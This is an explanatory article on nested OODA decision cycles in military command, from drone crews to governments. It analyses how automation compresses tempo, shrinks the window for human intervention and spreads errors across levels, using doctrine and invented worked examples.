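# Nested OODA loops in military command and the risks of automating them

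## Decision cycles and the levels of military command

Military command is the direction of armed forces by people who hold authority over them, from the leader of a gun crew to a head of government. At every level, they repeatedly find out what is happening, decide what to do, act or give orders, and look at the result. One full pass is a decision cycle, and the time it takes is the cycle time. A gun crew may complete a cycle in seconds, a theatre headquarters (the staff that runs a campaign across a whole region) in days, and a government in days or weeks. The cycles are nested, which means that people working in a slower, higher cycle set the aims and limits of the faster ones below it and observe their results. When machines take over some of the work, how much control people keep depends partly on how the cycles are nested.

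In a hypothetical drone strike, a crew watching a video feed sees a lorry that appears to carry a missile launcher, ten minutes' drive from a town. The crew has those ten minutes to decide whether it is a launcher and whether to fire. The theatre headquarters ranked launchers above bridges on its target list two days ago, and must now decide whether to pull a second aircraft off another task to help. The government agreed some weeks ago to strikes in this province, though not close to the border, and will have to revisit that decision if the strike kills civilians or the neighbouring state protests.

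The crew therefore works within limits that other people set before the lorry appeared. The intervention window is the time in which a human can still stop or change an action before its effect becomes irreversible. It closes for the crew when the missile can no longer be steered away, but it may close for the government before any minister has heard of the lorry.

### The OODA loop

John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot, developed the best-known model of a single decision cycle, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The decision-maker observes by taking in information from sensors, reports and their own eyes, then orients by fitting that information into a picture of what is going on. They then decide what to do, a choice Boyd also labelled a hypothesis, and test it by acting. They observe the result, and the cycle begins again.

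Boyd began with the dogfight. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, Boyd (2018) asked for a fighter that could lose and gain energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it, so that its pilot could force an attacker to overshoot. He then generalised the idea: a side that changes the situation faster than its adversary can form a picture of it will seem unpredictable and confuse the adversary. He called this getting inside the adversary's loop. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, listed the cases in which Boyd saw the same pattern: American F-86s against MiG-15s in Korea, the contest between two prototype fighters in 1974, the Israeli raid on Entebbe in 1976, and the German offensive of 1940 against a French army with a Maginot Line mentality. Boyd noticed the resemblance after the fact, so these cases illustrate his idea but cannot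 test it.

A fighter pilot does all four steps of the loop alone, while in a headquarters one group collects reports, another interprets them, a commander decides, and units elsewhere act. Boyd applied the loop to headquarters by treating it as the command-and-control process itself, so an enemy headquarters has a loop to get inside, just as an enemy pilot does.

Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act, and he described it as the store of their genetic heritage, cultural tradition and previous experience. Two crews can watch the same video of a lorry, and the crew that lost friends to a missile last week may see a launcher where the other sees a crane. In Boyd's last drawing of the loop, from the mid-1990s, an arrow runs from orientation to action, bypassing the decision step. Richards interprets this as intuitive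 action, in which a practised person recognises the situation and responds without weighing options. Someone who controls only the decision step therefore has rather little control if another person or a machine has already interpreted the situation for them.

People often reduce Boyd's work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", which INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, called an over-simplification. Boyd's slides do advise operating at a faster tempo than the adversary, but they also advise stretching out the adversary's time, which deception or jamming can do without any gain in one's own speed. Boyd's editor, Grant Hammond, explains that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down. Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, writes in an aide-memoire reproduced in *Speed versus Quickness* that Boyd came to see "quickness" as the crucial factor,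 and that people confuse it with raw speed because they forget that several opposing loops are interacting. A headquarters working from a false picture of the situation will make its mistakes sooner if it speeds up its cycle.

### Levels of war and echelons of command

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers engagements, in which units fight. The operational level covers campaigns, in which commanders arrange many engagements across a region and over weeks or months. The strategic level concerns national aims and the use of force as a whole. Scholars dispute whether the OODA loop describes strategic decisions.

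An echelon is a tier in the chain of command, such as a company, battalion, brigade, division or theatre headquarters. One level can contain several echelons. For example, an order for a single attack on a hill may pass through three echelons, from brigade to battalion to company, and remain at the tactical level.

Distinguishing echelons from levels helps to separate two problems. Each echelon adds delay, because its staff has to read the order from above, work out its own part and write another order. Each level has a different question to answer. The drone crew must decide whether the lorry is a launcher, its theatre headquarters whether launchers are worth more aircraft than bridges are, and the government whether it wants to be fighting in that province. The crew may therefore identify a launcher quickly and correctly even though striking it would not serve the government's aims.

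### How long the cycles take

Air operations have an unusually explicit timetable. An air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and controls flying across a theatre, issues an air tasking order that assigns aircraft to targets and other missions. Each order normally covers 24 hours. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016), building an order usually takes 44 to 96 hours, and detailed planning generally begins 72 hours before the order takes effect. People therefore speak of a 72-hour cycle.

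The air tasking cycle has six stages. The joint force commander, who commands all the services in the theatre, gives objectives and guidance. Planners then develop and rank targets. Specialists match weapons to the targets and allocate sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The centre writes and distributes the order. Units plan and fly the missions, and analysts then assess what the missions achieved.

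Since each order covers one day and takes about three to prepare, a centre usually works on at least five at once: one in assessment, one in execution, one in production, one in detailed planning and one in objectives and guidance. Detailed planning for Thursday's order starts on Monday, while crews are flying Monday's missions and analysts are still assessing Sunday's. Assessing a single day usually takes many days, so Thursday's plan is based partly on unconfirmed results.

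Much of this time is needed for ground crews to prepare aircraft, for aircrews to plan, and for the aircraft to fly from airfields that may be distant. Faster planning software would not shorten the flight.

In dynamic targeting, aircraft can hit a fleeting target within minutes of the information becoming available, while one day's order is still being carried out. The U.S. Air Force describes the belief that every strike takes 72 hours as a misperception. The steps of dynamic targeting are to find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A cycle of minutes thus already runs inside a cycle of days, and together they link the operational and tactical levels. Neither includes the government's cycle, so this doctrine is evidence about two adjacent levels, not the whole chain.

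The joint targeting cycle is a wider process in which the services together choose targets and match them with forces and other means. It has no fixed timetable, but the air tasking cycle uses its results and adds deadlines. At least 36 hours before an order takes effect, for example, the other services normally report which aircraft they can spare. A headquarters coordinates such deadlines through its battle rhythm, a daily schedule of meetings, briefings and reports. A report that misses the meeting where the commander ranks targets may have to wait for the next one, however quickly a sensor or computer produced it.

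Some officers have long wanted to loosen this timetable. In a conference speech reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Maj. Gen. Thomas Deale, then director of operations at Air Combat Command, called the 72-hour schedule of the 1991 Gulf War "archaic". He wanted strike aircraft to take off with only a general idea of where to go and to receive their targets near the end of the flight. This was an aspiration, and it would cut the time for choosing targets from days to hours or less. The doctrine quoted above dates from 2016, and the U.S. Air Force has since published a newer general statement, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0, Operations* (2025). Theatres may also set their own cycle lengths, so 72 hours is best read as a typical figure.

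### The one-third rule

Armies divide time between echelons by having each headquarters use one third of the available time for its own planning and leave two thirds to its subordinates. A brigade that receives an order 27 hours before an attack would therefore plan for nine hours and leave 18 to its subordinates. If the order arrived only nine hours before the attack, the brigade would plan for three hours and leave six.

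| Echelon | Keeps, of 27 hours | Passes down | Keeps, of 9 hours | Passes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 9 h | 18 h | 3 h | 6 h |
| Battalion | 6 h | 12 h | 2 h | 4 h |
| Company | 4 h | 8 h | 1 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min |

Each echelon that follows the rule passes on two thirds of the time it received. After three echelons, the platoons, which do much of the fighting, have (2/3)³ of the original time, or about 30 per cent. They are also the most exposed to delays higher up. If the brigade takes half of the 27 hours instead of a third, and the battalion and company still need their six and four hours, the platoons get three and a half hours instead of eight. The brigade, battalion and company are all within the tactical level.

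The hurried case is realistic. In *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning in a Time Constrained Environment*, written for the US Army's centre for lessons learned, Perez (2025) notes that junior leaders may have one to two hours to plan, compared with four to eight in training. Under the rule, a company gets one to two hours for its own planning when its brigade starts with roughly seven to thirteen and a half hours in total.

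Some commanders apply the same proportion to training. Training magazine's *Case Study* describes a tank task force preparing for exercises at the US Army's National Training Center. Its commander, Dibella, kept three of the nine days in the field for the task force as a whole and gave six to the company commanders, who divided theirs similarly with their platoons. The account covers one unit and does not isolate the effect of the rule, but the reason for the rule is clear, since the people who will carry out a plan need time to find its faults.

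### Mission command and command by negation

A superior must decide how much to leave to subordinates as well as how much time to give them. Under mission command, the superior states the purpose of an operation, known as the commander's intent, and subordinates choose the means. In Richards's example, a commander orders a lieutenant to secure a village by 17:00 and stop the enemy from advancing through his sector, while a neighbouring platoon makes the main effort on his right. The lieutenant replies that he may need until 19:00 because two of his heavy machine guns are unavailable. The commander accepts and asks only for updates on progress, and neither of them mentions a route or formation.

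This saves time because the lieutenant need not ask again whenever something changes, but it depends on both officers understanding the purpose in the same way. Boyd held that without such a common outlook, superiors cannot give subordinates freedom and keep their actions coherent. He still expected superiors to keep watching. He quoted the historian Martin van Creveld on General Yeshayahu Gavish, who listened in on his subordinate units' radio networks during the war of June 1967 and once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a subordinate headquarters. Gavish could do so because he had a source of information separate from that headquarters' reports.

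Under command by negation, a subordinate reports what he intends to do and then does it unless a superior objects. US Navy officers mark such messages UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed". The practice spread through the fleet in the 1980s, when airborne radar, undersea sensors and satellites were producing more information than one officer commanding a group of ships could handle. Captains gained autonomy, which freed the senior officer to follow the wider battle.

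When a subordinate has to ask for permission, a broken radio link stops the action, but under command by negation the action goes ahead. The captain cannot tell from silence whether the admiral agreed, was busy with another message or never received the report. The veto works only if the report arrives early enough for the superior to read it, understand it and answer. Another weakness is that a good tactical move for one ship can escalate a crisis that the government is trying to calm.

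Supervised automation has the same structure, with a machine in the captain's place. Military writers distinguish three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, the machine may propose an action but a human must approve each one.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can veto.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system has been started.

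Each label describes one cycle, and a chain of command contains many. A theatre commander may approve a list of targets, and hours later a missile may pick one vehicle out of a column without human help. A human is then in the loop at the operational level but not at the tactical level. The labels also leave out orientation. If software finds a lorry, classifies it as a launcher and shows the crew only the frames that support that classification, a human still approves the strike but has checked very little.

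Automation can affect this chain in three ways. Tempo compression shortens decision cycles at one or more levels. For example, software that classifies vehicles in seconds gives the drone crew more targets per hour than the theatre headquarters planned for. Intervention windows shrink when there is too little time between a machine's proposal and an irreversible act for a person to understand the proposal, or for a message to reach someone with the authority to stop the act. Failure propagation is the spread of an error to other levels, units or forces. Suppose the lorry was carrying a crane that was mistaken for a launcher. The crew reports a launcher destroyed, the headquarters moves its air defences because of that report, and the government assures the neighbouring state that it struck a military target.

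## Timing between levels and the time left for a human to intervene

A theatre headquarters makes decisions over days, while the crews it commands make them in minutes. This difference lets the headquarters see the results of many engagements before it changes its orders, but it also means that a crew, or a machine in the crew's place, can do something irreversible before anyone more senior hears of it. Whether a senior level can correct a junior one in time depends largely on how long each level's decision cycle takes compared with the one above it.

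### Rhythm from platoon to theatre

In "Patterns of Conflict", his long briefing on military history, Boyd asked how German armoured forces in the Second World War could move fast and change direction abruptly without losing cohesion. He first observed that each echelon from platoon to theatre has its own OODA loop, and that a loop takes longer the more events a commander has to consider. Faster rhythms at the bottom should therefore work "within the slower rhythm but larger pattern" of the levels above. This lets platoons take opportunities they would miss at the theatre's pace, while the larger pattern keeps their actions coordinated.

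Boyd thought that two German ideas connected the rhythms. One was the mission, as in mission command, which he described as a contract between a superior and a subordinate. The subordinate may object if he thinks the task is impossible with the troops he has. Such a contract links only two people, so to coordinate the many others around them Boyd turned to the *Schwerpunkt*, or focus of main effort, which everyone from theatre to platoon knows and supports. A platoon leader who knows that the main effort is at the northern bridge can decide within a minute, without asking anyone, to block the road leading to it.

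Nested command works best when officers can leave a great deal unsaid. General Günther Blumentritt, whom Boyd quotes, said officers could do this because they had received exactly the same training over long years of peace. A machine that takes over the platoon leader's decisions has not had that training, so somebody has to write down the limits that the officers would have left unspoken.

In a later briefing, "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd warned that rapidity and variety without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and then chaos. He also separated command, which means directing what people are to do, from control, which should mean finding out what they are doing without interfering. This kind of control suits a superior who trusts his subordinates, but someone supervising a machine also needs a way to intervene and enough time to do so.

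Boyd's account covers every level from the platoon to the strategic aim, but it is a theory with historical illustrations. He listed campaigns in which blitzkrieg succeeded, such as Poland in 1939 and France in 1940, and others in which it failed, such as Russia in the winter of 1941–42 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. He gave only places and dates, so the lists don't show whether the rhythms of the different levels fitted together better in the successful campaigns.

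Later planners drew mainly on Boyd's ideas about speed. According to *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from the Hague think tank HCSS, his ideas helped shape network-centric warfare, which the United States and NATO countries developed from the mid-1990s. Its advocates wanted to speed up decisions by combining better information, a shared picture of the battlefield and precision weapons.

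### Delays that faster decisions do not remove

Boyd often spoke of tempo, but his OODA model does not deal with it explicitly, as Blaha points out in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, a conference paper for NATO's science organisation. The diagram does not show how much faster a battalion's loop should run than its brigade's.

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, tried to fix this in 2005 with his "dynamic OODA loop". As Blaha describes it, he combined Boyd's loop with a model of decision-making in changing situations and explicitly included the delays. Control engineers call the wait before an action has any effect "dead time" and the time the effect then takes to build up "lag". Reports of the effect arrive even later.

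Suppose a brigade orders an artillery battery to move. Sending the order and packing up take ten minutes, the drive takes an hour, and the report of the guns' arrival takes another 15 minutes to reach the brigade's map. The brigade therefore sees the finished move 85 minutes after giving the order. Software that helps the commander decide in ten seconds does not shorten this delay. If he checks the map after half an hour, it will still show the guns in their old position, and he may wrongly conclude that the battery ignored him.

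Lu, Ma and Wang (2022), in *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, put a similar point into a formula. They also state plainly that OODA loops are nested, with the short fire-control loop of a close-range weapon inside longer ones. In their model the time for one full cycle has a lower limit:

T ≥ 4a + b + c + d

Here a is the time for one exchange of information, b the time to decide, c the time to move forces into place and d the time for the engagement. They wrote each term as the inverse of a rate, so a, for instance, is one divided by the number of exchanges per minute. In the total, a is counted four times because each of the four steps in the loop needs an exchange.

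With invented values of two minutes for each exchange, six for deciding, four for moving and two for engaging, the cycle takes at least 20 minutes. If software cuts the deciding to six seconds, the cycle still takes a little over 14 minutes. Halving the time for each exchange would save four more. To cut the cycle to 20 seconds, an armed force has to automate the sensing, the messages and the weapons as well as the decision. Lu and colleagues assumed this formula and did not test it against records of real operations. They simulated two tank forces fighting each other at a single level, and left stacking several loops to later work.

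### Planning horizons in an unmanned vehicle

Engineers who build autonomous vehicles must specify how often each part of the software runs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, developed a template for such software called 4D/RCS. In *4D/RCS*, Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002) wrote the template's second version for the US Army Research Laboratory, copying the army's chain of command so that commanders would find it familiar. Each unit of the software receives orders from the layer above, observes, plans, sends orders to the layer below and reports back. A human can do the work of any unit.

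To show how the layers fit together, they described an eight-layer battalion of crewed and robotic vehicles. They stressed that the numbers were only illustrative.

| Layer | Plans ahead for | New plan or command about every | Range of its maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 24 h | 2 h | 100 km |
| Company | 5 h | 30 min | 30 km |
| Platoon | 1 h | 5 min | 10 km |
| Section (a few vehicles) | 10 min | 1 min | 2 km |
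| Vehicle | 1 min | 5 s | 500 m |
| Subsystem, such as driving | 5 s | 0.5 s | 50 m |
| Component, such as steering | 0.5 s | 0.05 s | 5 m |
| Single motor | 0.05 s | 0.005 s | – |

Each layer's planning horizon is roughly five to twelve times as long as that of the layer below, and it matches the length of the tasks the layer is given. A battalion gives a company tasks that should take about five hours, which is how far ahead the company plans, and the company gives its platoons tasks of about an hour. Each layer revises its plan ten or twelve times within its own horizon. Higher layers cover more ground in less detail, so that neither a computer nor a staff officer has to handle a large area in fine detail. Boyd had given much the same reason for the slower rhythm of higher headquarters.

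Albus himself labelled the units of the architecture as OODA loops in the slides *Intelligent Control and Tactical Behaviors for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. He left out the company level and changed some of the numbers, so that each horizon was ten or twelve times as long as the one below it.

In this architecture, the lowest layer that can correct an error does so. If a wheel slips, the steering software compensates within a fraction of a second. If a ditch blocks the way, the driving software searches for a path around it. If the whole road is impassable, the problem goes up to the section, which may choose another route. Only problems that no lower layer can solve reach the battalion. This saves the higher layers a great deal of work, but they receive no report of errors that the lower layers fail to recognise.

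Albus and colleagues gave human operators access to every layer. An operator can change priorities, verify targets, authorise the use of weapons or halt the vehicle. But the timing of each layer limits what the operator can usefully do there. For example, a person can take over the steering but cannot check steering commands that change 20 times a second.

Radio links fail, so each vehicle also carries software copies of its superiors, called a surrogate chain of command. When a vehicle loses contact, these copies estimate what the section, platoon and company would have ordered so that the vehicle can carry on. A good lieutenant does the same from his knowledge of the commander's intent. But if the company commander calls off the attack five minutes after the link fails, the copy in the vehicle does not receive that order, and no human can stop the vehicle until somebody restores the link.

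All eight layers lie within the tactical level of war. The engineers intended the scheme to cover a whole theatre and periods of months, but their worked example stops at the battalion. The example shows how a designer can space out the cycles of several echelons, but it does not include a theatre headquarters or a government.

### Time-scale separation

Factory engineers have long known why the gap in timing between levels matters. In cascade control, one controller sets the target for another. In a steam-heated tank of liquid, for example, the outer controller measures the liquid's temperature and sets a target for the steam flow. The inner controller measures the flow and adjusts the valve to meet that target. If the pressure in the steam pipe drops, the inner controller opens the valve wider within seconds, and the liquid hardly cools.

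The outer controller can do its job only if the inner one has nearly finished before the outer one acts again. This is time-scale separation. Engineers usually want the inner loop to be at least three to five times as fast as the outer loop, and some prefer ten. The arithmetic of a simple lag explains the lower figures. If a controller closes the gap to its target at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, the share still open after a time t is

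e^(−t/τ)

where τ, the time constant, measures how slowly the loop responds. After one time constant 37 per cent of the gap remains, after three 5 per cent, and after five less than 1 per cent. An outer controller that waits for three to five time constants therefore sees an almost finished result.

The layers of 4D/RCS meet this rule, but the margin is smallest at the top, where people are most likely to be making the decisions. A battalion replans only four times more slowly than its companies, while a vehicle replans ten times more slowly than its driving software. The rule describes two adjacent loops in equipment whose behaviour engineers can measure beforehand. A battalion is less predictable than such equipment, and its enemy tries to keep it from settling, so a staff should not treat a factor of three to five as safe.

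A higher level that does not wait for its orders to take effect can overcorrect, as an invented example shows. A headquarters wants 12 drones over a sector and sees only four, so it orders eight more, which need 40 minutes to arrive. If it looks again after an hour, it sees 12 and orders no more. If new software lets it look every ten minutes, and it acts only on what it sees, it will order eight more after 10, 20 and 30 minutes as well. Each decision is quick and follows correctly from what is on the screen, but together they put 36 drones over the sector, 24 more than it wanted, which other sectors may have needed.

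The headquarters could avoid this by keeping count of the drones already on their way, so a higher level can safely act sooner if it knows what it has already started. It can also wait. In Blaha's account of the OODA loop, a decision-maker who needs more information may return to observing without acting.

By this reasoning, speeding up the lower cycle does not in itself cause instability. If a tactical cycle shrinks from 20 minutes to 20 seconds while the operational cycle above it stays at 24 hours, the tactical cycle goes from 72 to 4,320 times as fast as the operational one. Both ratios are far above what an engineer would ask for.

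The ratio can mislead, however, because the higher level has to wait for the results of each decision, and a faster computer at the lower level does not make them arrive sooner. A machine may choose a new target every 20 seconds, but the missile still has to fly, analysts still have to work out what it hit, and a neighbouring government may take two days to respond. Air operations centres already issue new orders before analysts have assessed the last missions.

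The higher level may feel it has to speed up to keep pace with the machines. In the battalion that Albus and colleagues describe, the staff replans at least every two hours and its companies every 30 minutes. If software allowed the battalion to issue a new plan every 20 minutes, companies would receive fresh orders before they had adjusted to the last ones, and would report on a plan the battalion had already dropped.

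A government that sped up its own decision cycle to match its drone crews might make worse decisions. *The Long Slow OODA Loop* suggests a reason, arguing that the longer a cycle lasts, the more it depends on education and study. A fighter pilot can act on a drilled response, but someone trying to foresee events years ahead cannot. This is a practitioner's opinion, since Lenane, who wrote the paper, ran a company in the car industry and draws his examples from business, chess and old campaigns.

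### How many acts fit into one higher cycle

A faster lower cycle gives the people who check it more work, even if the higher level keeps its old pace. In a hypothetical case, each tactical cycle ends in one irreversible act, such as a strike, and an officer needs five minutes to review each act.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical cycle | 20 min | 20 s |
| Acts in 24 hours | 72 | 4,320 |
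| Time to review all of them | 6 officer-hours | 360 officer-hours |
| Officers on duty at any moment | one, for a quarter of the day | 15, round the clock |

Keeping 15 officers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 45 officers. A headquarters that cannot find that many has to review fewer acts or spend less time on each. With its original six officer-hours, it can review every act for five seconds or one act in 60 for the full five minutes.

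Suppose that one act in 100 is a mistake, whether people or software carry it out, and that a full review always reveals it. Before automation there are about five mistakes a week, and the reviewer finds them all. Afterwards there are about 43 a day. An officer who reviews one act in 60, chosen at random, still finds about five mistakes a week, so the review log looks the same as before, but more than 42 mistakes a day are missed.

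Real software might make fewer mistakes, which would lower these figures. But because it acts 60 times as often as the people did, its error rate would have to be one-sixtieth of theirs to keep the total number of mistakes the same. It would have to make no mistakes at all to keep the number of undetected ones at zero under the same review. Software also tends to repeat a mistake under the same conditions. If it always misidentifies a certain kind of crane as a missile launcher, it may do so thousands of times before the next daily meeting, where someone could notice the pattern.

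The example assumes that the machine finds a target in every cycle, which is unlikely to continue for 24 hours. But targets tend to come in bursts, and 15 officers who can handle the average rate will fall behind during a burst. Experiments are needed to measure how much people miss when they check in a hurry.

### The intervention window

A review after the event can improve tomorrow's decisions, but it cannot stop today's missile. For that, a person has to act within the intervention window. Let L be the time from the machine's decision to its irreversible effect. Let D be the time a person needs to stop it:

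D = detection + reporting through each echelon + understanding + decision + order back

The person can stop the act only if D is shorter than L.

In another invented example, software decides to attack a lorry. The launcher fires five seconds later, and the missile flies for 95 seconds. An operator can steer it away until ten seconds before impact, so L, the time left to intervene after the decision, is 90 seconds. The operator watches the video at a console, while the next headquarters depends on the operator's report.

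| Step | Console operator | Next headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that something is wrong | 15 s | 15 s |
| Reporting upwards | – | 30 s |
| Understanding the situation | 15 s | 45 s |
| Deciding | 5 s | 20 s |
| Sending the order back | 5 s | 20 s |
| D | 40 s | 130 s |

The operator can stop the missile with 50 seconds to spare. The headquarters is 40 seconds too late, even though its officers have the authority to call off the strike and may understand the reasons for doing so better than the operator does. If every further echelon added another 90 seconds, an official four echelons above the operator would have more formal authority than either, but would need 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, to use it.

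If the headquarters watched the same video as the operator, it would not need the 30-second report, and D would fall to 100 seconds, which is still too long. If the headquarters could also redirect the missile itself, the order would take five seconds instead of 20. D would then fall to 85 seconds, and the headquarters would have five seconds left. But two people in different places could then give the same missile contradictory orders.

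The operator's margin looks comfortable only because there is one missile. Suppose the software makes a decision every 20 seconds and the operator reviews them one at a time, taking the full 40 seconds for each. The second decision has to wait for the first, so 60 seconds pass between the machine's decision and the operator's order. The delay grows to 80 seconds for the third decision and 100 seconds for the fourth, which the software makes one minute after it starts. Since 100 seconds is longer than L, the fourth decision becomes irreversible before the operator can stop it, and the delay keeps growing for later ones. An operator who skips decisions that can no longer be stopped can still review at most half of them. A shorter machine cycle can therefore leave the operator too little time to intervene, even when each missile's flight time is unchanged.

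Some of the terms in D have no upper limit. If nobody notices that the lorry is a crane, detection never happens, however good the rest of the chain is. If the radio is jammed, the order back never arrives. A designer who uses average times will also underestimate D on bad days, because an operator who needs 40 seconds on average may well need 100 after a night without sleep.

### Ways to gain time

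A commander can try to shorten D or lengthen L. More screens and faster radios shorten D, but people still have to understand the information and decide, and Blaha notes that they can only process information so fast. Lengthening L is often more promising because designers and commanders can settle much of it before the fighting starts.

A holding point is a place in the sequence where the machine has to pause before it goes on. A recallable weapon is one that people can still divert or disarm after launch. The effect of each on the example above is easy to work out:

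| Arrangement | L | Console operator, D = 40 s | Next headquarters, D = 130 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, missile not recallable | 5 s | 35 s too late | 125 s too late |
| Pause of 60 s before launch, missile not recallable | 65 s | 25 s to spare | 65 s too late |
| No pause, missile recallable | 90 s | 50 s to spare | 40 s too late |
| Pause of 60 s before launch, missile recallable | 150 s | 110 s to spare | 20 s to spare |

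Only the combination gives the headquarters a chance to intervene. However, recalling a missile requires a working link, and an enemy who jams the link in flight makes recall impossible. A pause on the ground needs no link if the machine stays paused until a human approves the launch. L then lasts as long as the human wants. If the human has only a veto, the launch goes ahead unless the human uses it within 60 seconds.

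Waiting is risky because the lorry may reach the town in the meantime, where a strike would endanger more people, or it may turn out to be a launcher after all and fire. The risk is highest in defence, where the enemy's attack sets the deadline and missing it is as irreversible as firing. If a ship detects an incoming missile 50 seconds before impact, a pause of 60 seconds means that the ship does not defend itself.

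Limits set in advance move the human decision to before the machine starts. A government may allow strikes in one province but not near the border, and a commander may restrict a system to certain hours, areas or kinds of target. They can take days to decide, and nobody has to stop a strike that the software cannot order. But a limit helps only against dangers that somebody foresaw. If the software mistakes a lorry with a crane for a permitted target, these limits will not prevent a strike on it far from the border and during permitted hours.

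Limiting how many acts the machine can take helps with unforeseen errors if the limit also controls the pace. In the review example, a cap of 72 acts a day would bring the review work back to six officer-hours a day. But at one act every 20 seconds, the machine could reach that cap in 24 minutes, long before the next daily meeting. A cap of three acts an hour allows the same daily total and gives the reviewing officer 20 minutes for each act.

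For the ship with 50 seconds before impact, a cap of this kind would be as dangerous as a pause. Its captain has to set in advance the directions, speeds and hours for which the system may treat an approaching object as a missile. The captain can still switch the system off once it is running, but probably not in time to save an airliner that fits those criteria.

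## How an error or a clash passes from one level to another

If a ship's defences shoot down an airliner because it fitted the criteria for a missile, the mistake is at first tactical. It becomes operational when the captain reports that he has beaten off an attack and the theatre headquarters sends aircraft against the supposed attacker. It becomes strategic when those aircraft cross a border. An error can move up the chain of command in reports, down it in orders, and sideways between units that share data or software. It can also pass through an opponent, whose reaction gives the force something new to observe.

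An error at one level does not always pass to another. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A crew whose drone crashes can no longer watch the lorry, but the headquarters can send another drone and carry on with the campaign.

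### Up the chain, in reports

A headquarters observes the battle largely through its subordinates' reports. When the software mistook the crane lorry for a launcher, it may have been only 70 per cent confident. The crew still reports "launcher destroyed", because the form has no space for doubt about the result. Nobody above the crew has seen the video, so the headquarters doesn't learn of the uncertainty and takes one launcher off its count.

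Adding up such reports makes the error larger. If crews destroy ten lorries, each with a 70 per cent chance of being a launcher, the headquarters lowers its count of enemy launchers by ten, although the crews have probably destroyed only about seven. If the enemy started with 12, the headquarters counts two left when there are probably about five. A commander relying on that count might send a convoy that they would have held back had they known the likely number.

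Chin and colleagues list several ways sensing can fail, including distortion, too little detail, indicators that lag behind events, and complete loss of a sensor. Losing a sensor is probably the least deceptive, because people notice a blank screen and ask questions, whereas a wrong count of launchers looks just like a correct one.

The mistake becomes hardest to find when people judge the result of a strike with the same data that led to it. Software that mistook the crane's boom for a launch rail may well mistake the wreckage for that of a launcher, and so confirm the strike. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, describe a decision loop that becomes "self-referential" in this way. Commanders infer results instead of observing them, and may believe an operation is working because the model's outputs agree with one another. Annett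 and Giordano recommend continually checking the outputs against conditions on the ground, but this takes some of the time the software was meant to save, so hurried staff will be tempted to skip it. The essay deals with the link between tactical effects and the commander's picture of them, and it gives no cases or measurements.

### Down the chain, in orders

One mistaken order can cause many mistaken acts. A staff officer might tell the software to treat any lorry leaving a certain depot at night as a launcher, without knowing that the depot also supplies a hospital. A human crew given this order would probably notice the medical markings and ask about them. Such questions slow the operation, but headquarters learns from them that its order is wrong. The software would apply the rule and report results without raising objections. With a tactical cycle of 20 seconds and enough lorries, it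 could order 180 strikes in the first hour.

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) also point out that a series of procedures, orders and judgements comes before a soldier's first shot, whereas an AI weapon can carry out a higher-level decision almost at once. They describe how US Navy ships with the Aegis air-defence system deal with this speed. Before a deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares packages of automated behaviour, which the captain can later activate. The board has time to argue about a rule, and its members are likely to notice different faults in it. Any fault they all miss will affect every object that meets the rule.

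How much harm a bad permission can do also depends on the weapon. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the damage a failing system could do before a human can correct it. He compares four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same seeker to recognise them. Two of the weapons exist, and the others are hypothetical drones.

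| Weapon | What a human approves | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before a human steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | One known or likely radar | About 4½ minutes | One |
| Harpy, a munition that circles and searches | Any radar in a wide area | More than 2½ hours | One |
| Drone that asks before each strike | Each radar | Hours | One |
| Drone that strikes without asking | Any radar in a wide area | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

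A commander who launches 20 Harpies under a mistaken rule can stop further launches but may be unable to recall those already in the air. Scharre adds that an army can send a drone on patrol before any fighting has started. If that drone needs no approval to fire, the commander who sends it out may have delegated to it the government's decision about whether to begin hostilities.

### Sideways, through shared data and software

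The onboard computers of eight American F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, according to a retired general's television interview cited by Scharre. Testing had not revealed the fault, and all eight aircraft failed together because they carried the same software. Scharre writes that people differ so much that thousands of them are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at the same time, and he calls this diversity a source of resilience against mass failure.

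Independent errors and shared errors can have the same average rate but different consequences. Suppose 100 crews each look at a crane one morning, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a launcher. If the crews judge independently, they will make an average of one mistake a morning, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If 100 copies of one program look at cranes under the same conditions, and those conditions mislead it on one morning in 100, the average is still one mistake a morning, but all 100 mistakes happen on the same morning. A headquarters can absorb one wrong strike and investigate it, but 100 at once may look to the other side like a deliberate offensive.

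Armed forces may end up with versions of the same model even if they buy from several suppliers. Feldman and colleagues note that training a large model is slow and costly, so there is often only one "best" model for a given set of data. Developers adapt it to new tasks by retraining a small part of it, and its weaknesses are likely to survive in every adapted version. If the model is public, an enemy can download it and look for those weaknesses at leisure. Feldman and colleagues recommend building several different models for the same task, but this costs more, and commercial developers have little reason to do it because they compete on performance.

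### Checks that share one picture

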